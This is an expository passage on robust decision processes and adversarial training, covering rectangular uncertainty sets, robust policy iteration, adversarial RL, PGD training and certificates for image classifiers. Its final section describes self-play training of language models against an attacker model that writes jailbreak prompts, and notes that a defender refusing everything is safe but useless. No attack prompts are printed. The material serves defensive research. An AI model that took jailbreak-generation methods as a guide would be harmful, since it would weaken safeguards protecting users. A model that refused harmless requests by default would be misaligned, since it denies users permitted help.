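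An s-rectangular process with convex sets is a simultaneous-move game. Nature chooses the transition probabilities before seeing the planner's action, so the planner may gain by randomizing. The smuggler's game from the section on stochastic games is an example. Let q be the probability that the guard rests. If the smuggler waits, they face the same choice the next night with probability q and otherwise get the cargo across. If they cross, they succeed with probability q. The same q applies to both actions, so the set of possible transition probabilities is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular.

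The value of this game is 2 − √2, about 0.59, which the smuggler secures by mixing the two actions. Waiting every night or crossing every night guarantees only 0. If nature could choose a separate q for each action, as in the sa-rectangular form, it would set q = 1 when the smuggler waits and q = 0 when they cross. The value would then be 0, because the guard would in effect see whether the smuggler was crossing.

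A stochastic game can also be turned into a robust process. In each state, nature chooses a mixture q of the column player's actions, which gives the transition probabilities $\sum_j q_jP(s'\mid s,i,j)$ for every row i. The column player's actions also affect the payoffs, so each next state is labelled with the payoff just earned, and the planner receives that payoff as the reward.

Because of this correspondence, robust processes share the computational difficulties of stochastic games. The smuggler's value is irrational, so no single linear program with rational data can solve every s-rectangular process. In the sa-rectangular form, the robust Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions of a minimum over distributions, which is the same obstacle to a linear program as in turn-based games. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) notes that if an s-rectangular set is a polyhedron, finitely many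 actions are enough to represent nature's choices. The polynomial-time approximation from 2026 also covers robust processes whenever linear programming can evaluate the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation.

The two models still differ in that the column player in a stochastic game may react to the history, whereas nature picks its table once. With discounting, this makes no difference in the two rectangular forms above, because both sides have optimal stationary strategies. It can matter with long-run averages, because near-optimal strategies in games such as the Big Match use the opponent's past actions. Grand-Clément therefore cautions that the theorem of Mertens and Neyman does not transfer directly to s-rectangular processes.

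### What goes wrong without rectangularity

Wiesemann and colleagues proved that the robust problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst-case total of a given strategy is NP-hard.

Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues in which the planner has no choices. The process moves between n towns joined by one-way roads, and the planner earns 1 on every visit to the starting town, including the first. Nature chooses the probability of each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must those of the roads into it. The condition on incoming roads links the probabilities at different towns, so the set of allowed probabilities is not rectangular.

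Under the rule, the average time between visits to the starting town is at most n rounds. Varying the return time around a fixed average raises the discounted total, because early returns add more than late ones take away. Nature therefore can't reduce the total below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, which is about 1.54 for ten towns and γ = 0.9. The total reaches this bound only if every return takes exactly n rounds, which is possible if and only if some tour visits every town once before returning. Deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-complete.

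In a rectangular process, by contrast, once the planner's strategy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are the available distributions. The problem is also much easier if only the rewards are uncertain. The discounted total is then the sum of the rewards weighted by visit counts that nature can't change, so it is linear in the rewards. With a finite list of possible rewards, one linear program finds an optimal stationary strategy, even without rectangularity.

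A planner may also need memory when the set is not convex. Suppose the same one of two doors always hides a prize of 1, but the planner does not know which. Each attempt takes two rounds, and the prize arrives in the second. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary strategy picks a door at random every time and has value 2.37. A planner who remembers the first result can get the prize on every later attempt, which raises the value to 4.29. If nature could also choose a table in which each door has the prize with probability 1/2 on every attempt, there would be nothing to learn, and the value would fall to 2.37.

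These failures are hard to avoid by changing the equation. Grand-Clément proves that, for convex compact sets, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct value for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. A particular problem may still be easy even if its set is not s-rectangular.

### Are rectangular sets too pessimistic?

Rectangularity lets nature choose the worst probabilities in every state at once. Suppose a delivery has ten stages, each with an estimated 0.1 probability of losing the goods, but each probability could be as high as 0.2. The estimated chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With a rectangular set, the worst case is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If the ten estimates come from separate data, they are very unlikely to all be too low by the full amount. Limiting the total increase across all stages to 0.2 gives a worst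 case of about 28 per cent.

Such a limit corresponds to the budgets in robust optimisation. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a single budget for the whole transition table as an example of a non-rectangular set. States are also linked when the probabilities depend on shared parameters or when the planner uses a joint confidence region. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) explains that the Bellman equation typically fails for these sets. More realistic sets are therefore often harder to compute with.

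One remedy is to move from the sa-rectangular to the s-rectangular form, which raised the smuggler's guarantee from 0 to 0.59. This move is justified only if nature can't respond to the action taken.

Another remedy is a factor model. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) assumes that a few common factors drive the transitions in all states. Each row of the table is a known weighted average of r distributions, and nature chooses these distributions from independent sets. When the rewards do not depend on the next state, the robust problem is tractable and has an optimal strategy without randomisation. Grand-Clément proves that in this case every stationary strategy has the same worst-case value as it would if nature could choose separately for each state and action from the distributions the model allows there. The links between states therefore do not improve the worst case, and a factor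 model is less pessimistic only if it allows fewer distributions for each action. If the rewards depend on the next state, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with one factor.

A planner can also give up the worst-case rule. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, 2021) describes methods that maximise a weighted average over several models or minimise the largest regret. In the safe-or-risky example, always playing safe has a maximum regret of 3.8, when p is 0.05, while always taking the risk has a maximum regret of 2.9, when p is 0.2. Minimax regret therefore selects the risky strategy of these two. An equal weighting of the two extreme values of p also selects it, because the risky action is then worth 10.5 on average. Both rules avoid some of the worst-case rule's pessimism, but the problems Steimle considers are also NP-hard to solve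 exactly.

Collecting more data is the least controversial remedy. If the risky action kept ending the stream in a tenth of trials, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval would fall below 1/9 after about 2,800 trials, and the robust planner would switch to the risky action.

### A fast algorithm that can loop forever

Hoffman and Karp's strategy iteration also solves rectangular robust processes, where researchers usually call it robust policy iteration. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that, for a fixed discount factor, it is strongly polynomial when the uncertainty sets limit the largest error in any transition probability. Each round takes a lot of computation, however, because it must compute nature's best reply to the planner's current strategy.

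In 1969 Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a fast algorithm that starts with a guess of the value in each state. It solves the matrix game in every state, fixes both players' mixtures and computes the value of that pair from a system of linear equations. Van der Wal showed in 1978 that the algorithm can cycle. Jerzy Filar and Boleslaw Tolwinski proposed a modification to fix this in 1991. They measured the error of a guess by its residual, the difference between the guess and the result of applying the Bellman operator to it. Their algorithm moves only part of the way towards the new values and shortens the step until the sum of the squared residuals falls by enough.

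They published a proof that this algorithm converges. Julien Pérolat and colleagues found a gap in the proof in 2016 but thought the algorithm worked anyway. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states and γ = 0.6. State 1 has a reward of −√2/2, about −0.71, after which the minimiser chooses whether to move to state 2 or state 3. Play then stays in that state forever, with a reward at every step of −1/2 in state 2 or 1/2 in state 3. The maximiser has no choices.

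If all guesses start at 0, the minimiser's two actions look equally good. Suppose the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of state 3. The new values are then about 0.04, −1.25 and 1.25. Once the guesses move any fraction t of the way towards these values, state 2 looks worse than state 3 for the maximiser, so the minimiser prefers to go to state 2. The sum of squared residuals becomes about 1 + 0.12t + 1.13t², which exceeds its starting value of 1 for every positive t, so the algorithm keeps shortening the step without ever finding an acceptable one.

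Badger and colleagues' replacement, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration, takes the same fast step and then checks the largest residual. If it is more than γ times its previous value, the algorithm either applies value iteration to the new guesses until the residual falls to that level, or discards them and applies one round of value iteration to the old guesses. Apart from small numerical errors, each round therefore makes at least as much guaranteed progress as a round of value iteration, and the algorithm can't cycle. The table gives median running times in seconds for the larger test problems.

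| Problem | New algorithm | Filar–Tolwinski | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic games | 2.3 | 2.4 | 253 |
| Inventory | 84.8 | 86.9 | 23,630 |
| Gambler's ruin | 54.3 | 77.1 | 106.6 |
| Gridworld | 23.7 | 23.3 | 145.2 |

The last three problems are robust decision processes. The new algorithm was between 2 and about 280 times as fast as value iteration. On smaller problems, where the team also ran Hoffman and Karp's method, it was roughly two to four times as fast as that method. The Filar–Tolwinski algorithm usually finished about as quickly as the new one, so the repair mainly adds the guarantee. The 1969 shortcut was just as fast on most problems but cycled on some inventory problems.

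### Reinforcement learning against a trained adversary

All these algorithms need an explicit uncertainty set and a list of states, and a robot has far too many states to list. In 2017 Lerrel Pinto, James Davidson, Rahul Sukthankar and Abhinav Gupta introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which one neural network controls a simulated robot and a second, the adversary, takes the place of nature and pushes the robot with forces of limited strength. The two networks train in turns, each against a fixed version of the other, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. In tests with simulated walking and swimming robots, the resulting controllers coped better with changes in mass and friction than controllers trained without an adversary, and they also performed better when there were no disturbances.

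Training in turns works in the safe-or-risky example, because the worst value of p is 0.2 whatever the planner does. In the smuggler's game it can cycle without either side learning to mix its actions. If the smuggler always waits, the guard's best reply is to rest. The smuggler then learns to cross, the guard learns to patrol, and the smuggler goes back to waiting. In 2020 Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar showed that alternating updates can fail even in linear control problems with quadratic costs, where the learned controller may make a system unstable.

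The method also loses the worst-case guarantee, because a trained adversary finds only an approximate best reply. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues reported in 2020 that robots trained against one adversary were still vulnerable to new ones, and that training against a randomly chosen member of a population of adversaries made them more robust. The Go programs described in the section on repeated play also remained vulnerable to new adversaries after several rounds of attack and defence.

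Some adversaries change what the planner sees instead of what happens next, for example by adding noise to a robot's sensor readings. The planner then no longer knows the current state, so this is not a robust decision process in the sense used here. Sa-rectangular processes always have a stationary strategy that is best from every starting state, but Huan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that there may be no such strategy when the adversary changes the observations.

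## Adversarial training of neural networks

An adversary who alters observations is easier to study when there is only one decision to make, such as labelling a picture. A neural network trained in the ordinary way can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy whose pixels differ too little for a person to notice. Adversarial training adds such altered copies to the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a robust optimisation problem:

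$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here θ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and L is the loss on an image x with correct label y. The attacker knows the weights and chooses a separate change δ for each image, altering each pixel by at most ε.

A small value of this objective guarantees that an attacker can fool the network on only a small share of images. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. An image that the network misclassifies has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because its correct label has a probability of at most 1/2. If the average worst-case loss is 0.07, an attacker can therefore fool the network on at most about 10 per cent of images. The inner maximum has no exact formula for deep networks, so training has to search for it.

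### The training loop

Each update of the weights takes three steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the allowed range.
2. Compute how the loss on each image depends on its pixels. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Repeat this several times.
3. Compute how the loss on the altered images depends on the weights, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

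Step 2 is projected gradient ascent, and "projection" refers to pulling the pixels back:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_xL(\theta,x^t,y)\big).$$

For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 1), three such steps of 0.1 from the inputs (1, 2, 1) lead to (0.7, 2.3, 0.7), the exact worst case for ε = 0.3. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, for pixel values from 0 to 255, so each update took eight gradient computations instead of one.

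Step 3 treats the altered images as fixed, although the most damaging change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is continuously differentiable and step 2 finds an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, because their loss has kinks and the search is approximate. The loss under attack still fell steadily during training in the experiments.

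Mądry and colleagues also tested how well the search worked. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely, without outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but it doesn't rule out a rare, far more damaging change to an image.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The standard test is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' network labelled 95.2 per cent of the test images correctly. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3 per cent on unaltered images and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step attack. Attacks of this strength reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to about zero. The gain required a large network. Small networks trained against the same attack gave every image the same label.

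Those figures are now out of date. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for ε = 8/255, the same limit with pixel values rescaled from 0 to 1. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed a 2024 network by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues in first place. That network labels 93.7 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 73.7 per cent under attack. Much of the progress since 2017 has come from larger networks and synthetic training images.

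A common test matters because a weak attack makes any defence look good. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who created AutoAttack, used it to retest more than 50 defended networks. They often measured accuracy more than ten percentage points below the published figure.

### Which conditions of the minimax theorem fail

Adversarial training meets only some of the conditions in Sion's version of the minimax theorem.

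| Condition | In adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Convex strategy sets, at least one of them compact | Holds, since the allowed pixel changes form a box |
| Continuity | Holds for the usual losses |
| Loss quasi-convex in the weights | Fails |
| Loss quasi-concave in the pixel changes | Fails |

Even a network with two weights can violate the third condition. Suppose it multiplies its input by u and then by w, and should output 1 when the input is 1. The squared-error loss is (uw − 1)². It is 0 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but 1 at their midpoint (0, 0), so the weights with low loss do not form a convex set.

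The evidence against the fourth condition comes from the restarts, which ended at many separate maxima. The loss was lower on the line between any two maxima, as in the game with payoff (x − y)².

Without these conditions, the order of moves can matter. Mądry and colleagues' network was 50.0 per cent accurate against a seven-step attack computed on the network itself. It was 64.2 per cent accurate when they computed the attack on an independently trained copy, and 86.0 per cent when that copy was trained without attacks. Attacks computed without the network's weights did less damage, although a better attack of this kind might have done more.

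The fast algorithms for matrix games no longer apply either. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) write in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that the inner maximum alone is usually NP-hard to compute. Adversarial training also lacks the pair of matching guarantees that proves a solution is optimal in a matrix game.

### How hard local solutions are to find

When minimising a nonconvex loss, one normally settles for a point that small moves cannot improve much. The counterpart in adversarial training is a local min-max point, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain more than a tolerance τ by moving a short distance. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that such points always exist for smooth payoffs if the distance is short enough. Finding one is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding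 a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. If the players may move any distance, even deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard.

Minimisation is easier because every descent step lowers the loss by at least a fixed amount until the point is nearly stationary. Since the loss is bounded below, this takes at most on the order of 1/τ steps for a fixed smoothness. With two players, one can undo the other's progress, and the point may circle or spiral as in the xy game.

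The 2020 proof relied on joint constraints, under which one player's choice limits what the other may do. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that the problem with such constraints can be PPAD-hard even if the payoff is bilinear, as in a matrix game. But adversarial training has no joint constraints, because the allowed pixel changes are the same whatever the weights are. The case without them stayed open until February 2026, when Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that it is also PPAD-hard.

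That result depends on the unproved assumption that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) removed the assumption for methods that learn about the payoff only by evaluating it and its gradient. In the worst case, these methods need a number of evaluations exponential in the number of variables, even for moderate precision and however fast the computation between evaluations is.

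The problem remains hard even when the payoffs are simple. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding symmetric solutions is PPAD-complete for quadratic payoffs. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved that finding any local solution is hard, even if each variable appears in at most three terms.

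High precision is hard to reach even with few variables. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, studied games in which each player picks a single number. Any deterministic method needs on the order of 1/√τ evaluations in the worst case to reach precision τ, so each extra digit roughly triples the work. If a method could inspect the payoff's program and run in time polynomial in the number of digits, it would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in CLS, a class of local search problems inside PPAD that researchers believe to be hard.

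These theorems rule out a general guarantee that descent and ascent will quickly find a point that is stable for both players. They concern payoffs built to be difficult, so they don't prove that training any particular network is hard. The designer also moves first, and so does not strictly need such a point. If the payoff is concave in the attacker's choice, a number of evaluations polynomial in 1/τ and the number of variables is enough to find one.

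### What randomising restores

Mixed strategies closed the gap in the 2×2 game, and they can do the same here. In an example by Meunier and colleagues, half the inputs are at 0 with the label −, a quarter are at −1 with the label +, and a quarter are at 1 with the label +. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. Classifier A outputs + only for inputs below −1/2, and classifier B outputs + only for inputs above 1/2.

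The attacker moves all the + inputs to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong. It then only has to choose where to send the inputs that started at 0. The table gives the resulting error rates.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Move to −1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Move to 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Either classifier alone has a worst-case error rate of 1, while choosing between them by coin toss lowers it to 3/4. An attacker who also tosses a coin can guarantee an error rate of at least 3/4, so 3/4 is the value of the game. The example shows only how mixing helps with a given pair of classifiers, since a classifier that always answers − would do better than the mixture, with an error rate of 1/2.

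Meunier and colleagues prove that the min-max equals the max-min if the designer may use any probability distribution over networks and the attacker any distribution over allowed changes. The loss must be bounded and satisfy a mild continuity condition. The proof does not require the loss to be convex in the weights, because the expected loss is linear in both distributions.

For a finite list of networks, the best mixture is the solution of a convex problem, and a method like those for repeated play finds it. But each round needs a nearly worst-case attack on the current mixture, and finding one is NP-hard. So although mixing restores the value of the game, it doesn't provide a fast way to compute it. The mixtures tested on CIFAR-10 were only a little more than one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single network, and training two networks took about four times as long as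 training one.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who incurs a small penalty for altering images in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. Such an attacker changes only the images that can be pushed across the classifier's boundary. The designer's best reply is to relabel the region where those images land, but the attacker then prefers to alter other images. No pair of pure strategies is stable, and for any single classifier, some mixture of two does better. Without the penalty, a pure equilibrium can exist, because the attacker loses nothing by making pointless changes.

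In their experiment, a mixture of two networks had an accuracy of 55 per cent under attack, against 42 per cent for one adversarially trained network. But in 2022 Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag showed that the attack used in such tests works badly on mixtures. Mixtures were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network under an attack designed for them.

Randomising also fails if the attacker can keep trying. If the system draws a new network for each query, a change that works half the time has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

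### Alternating training that never settles

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) treat adversarial training as a game in which each player in turn plays a best reply to the other's last move. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier.

Suppose an input averages 0.1 for images of class + and −0.1 for class −, and the attacker can shift it by 0.3. If the classifier gives this input a positive weight, the attacker shifts the + average to −0.2. Training on the shifted data then makes the weight negative. The attacker responds by shifting the + average to 0.4, and retraining makes the weight positive again. If there are many such weak inputs, the weights as a whole never converge.

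The game has a pure equilibrium, in which the classifier ignores every input whose average is smaller than the attacker's maximum shift. In this equilibrium, the attacker shifts the input in the example by only 0.1, which gives the two classes the same average. An attacker that best-responds to the previous classifier never reaches this equilibrium, because it always shifts the input by the full 0.3.

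For linear classifiers, the remedy is to minimise the exact worst-case loss. In deep network training, the weights change only slightly between attacks, so the cycle need not appear in the same form. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) notes that equilibrium theory for adversarial training covers only toy models, but it attributes a practical problem to a similar cause. Late in training, networks often become more robust on the training images and less robust on new ones. The paper traces this to memorised features that an attacker can easily change.

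### Attacks and certificates

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. A certificate proves that no allowed change to a given image can alter the label the network assigns it, so the fraction of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound.

One way to obtain a certificate is linear relaxation. Most networks are built from units that output max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of earlier values. If a can range from l to u, with l < 0 < u, the output h satisfies

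$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge a,\qquad h\le\frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}.$$

Replacing each unit with these inequalities turns the search for the worst change into a linear program. Its optimal value is an upper bound, possibly a loose one, on the harm such a change can do.

Suppose a network has one input, which the attacker can shift by any d between −1 and 1. It has two units, h₁ = max(0, d) and h₂ = max(0, −d), and its margin is 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. Each unit can reach 1, so bounding them separately only shows that the margin is at least −0.5, which doesn't rule out a change of label. The relaxation gives h₁ ≤ (1 + d)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − d)/2. Adding these inequalities gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the attacker can't change the label. The sum is a dual proof, like the one that limited the workshop's earnings.

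The bound is exact here, but the relaxation still has slack. At d = 0 it allows both units to equal 1/2, although both are 0. This slack builds up from layer to layer, so researchers usually train networks to keep the bounds tight, which lowers the networks' accuracy. Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported results for networks trained this way in 2024. In 2022 Bohang Zhang and colleagues had obtained a higher certified accuracy with networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs.

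| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Unaltered images (%) | Altered images (%) | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3 | 45.8 | Measured under attack |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7 | 73.7 | Measured under attack |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | 55 | 40 | Certified |
| De Palma and colleagues, 2024 | 53 | 35 | Certified |

The difference between 73.7 and 40 means that networks with proofs have been much less accurate than networks without them. It does not mean that the first figure is wrong, because the rows describe different networks.

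Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed into a practical method in 2019, works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p > 1/2, the answer stays the same for every change of length less than

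$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Length here means the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the safe length is 0.64. The reason is that a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the winning label cannot lose its majority at once. The probability p has to be estimated from samples, so the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 per cent.

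On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of test images against changes of length 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent in 2022 by using an image generator to remove the noise before classifying. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and changing each by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, more than three times 0.5.

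### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on unaltered images by about eight percentage points. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. In their type of example, one signal is right 90 per cent of the time and is too strong for the attacker to reverse. Another 100 signals are weak, each averaging 0.2 in the direction of the correct label with a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the weak signals gives the right label 97.7 per cent of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on them. An attacker who can shift each weak signal by 0.4 reverses their averages and cuts this accuracy to 2.3 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong signal is right 90 per cent of the time with or without an attack.

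The usual reply is that photographs need not be like this. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that any two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes differ by at least about 0.21 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 (about 0.031) cannot make two such images identical. So there is a classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images. The open problem is how to learn one that also works on new images.

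Later results partly support this reply. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is only 1.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary network of 2017, but ordinary networks have improved since then, so the current gap is larger. *VanillaBench* cautions that comparing leaderboards also mixes the effect of adversarial training with differences in network design. Another approach combines an accurate network with a robust one. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* lists such a combination with 95.2 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 68.1 per cent under AutoAttack.

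Perfect robustness may be impossible under the benchmark's rules, because some of the allowed changes alter an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent, and estimated that people would do no better.

### Language models trained against an attacker

For a language model, the attacker's move is a prompt, which is not limited by a perturbation bound ε. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu and colleagues (2025) jointly train an attacker that writes prompts and a defender that answers them. A reward function scores each exchange, and a score of at least 0 counts as safe. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

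A defender at a Nash equilibrium provably gives a safe response to every prompt. If the defender always has some response that scores at least 0, such as a refusal, the value of the game is at least 0, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that value even against prompts that never came up in training.

The theorem requires an exact equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard to reach in practice. It also assumes that the reward function judges safety correctly. *MAGIC* (2026) adds that the guarantee covers only the average score for each prompt. Suppose a harmful answer scores −1, a refusal 0 and a helpful, safe answer 1. If refusal is the best response to some prompts, the game's value is 0, and an equilibrium defender could answer another prompt harmfully half the time and helpfully half the time, for an average of 0. *MAGIC* treats the game as sequential, with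 the defender replying after seeing the prompt, and derives a stronger guarantee that every response at its equilibrium is safe.

A defender that refuses every request would be safe but useless, which is another form of the accuracy trade-off. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) therefore also trains the defender to answer harmless requests directly. It gives the attacker and defender separate rewards that need not be opposites, so the minimax theorem no longer applies. It also uses a separate model for each. In Liu and colleagues' method the two share weights, which is a further departure from the theory, where each player chooses a strategy independently.

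Liu and colleagues reported that their defender was 65.5 per cent more robust on WildJailbreak, a safety benchmark, than one trained against a fixed attacker, which is evidence that training both sides together helps. But a benchmark is a fixed list of prompts, so, as with the Go programs, a good result does not rule out a successful new attack.
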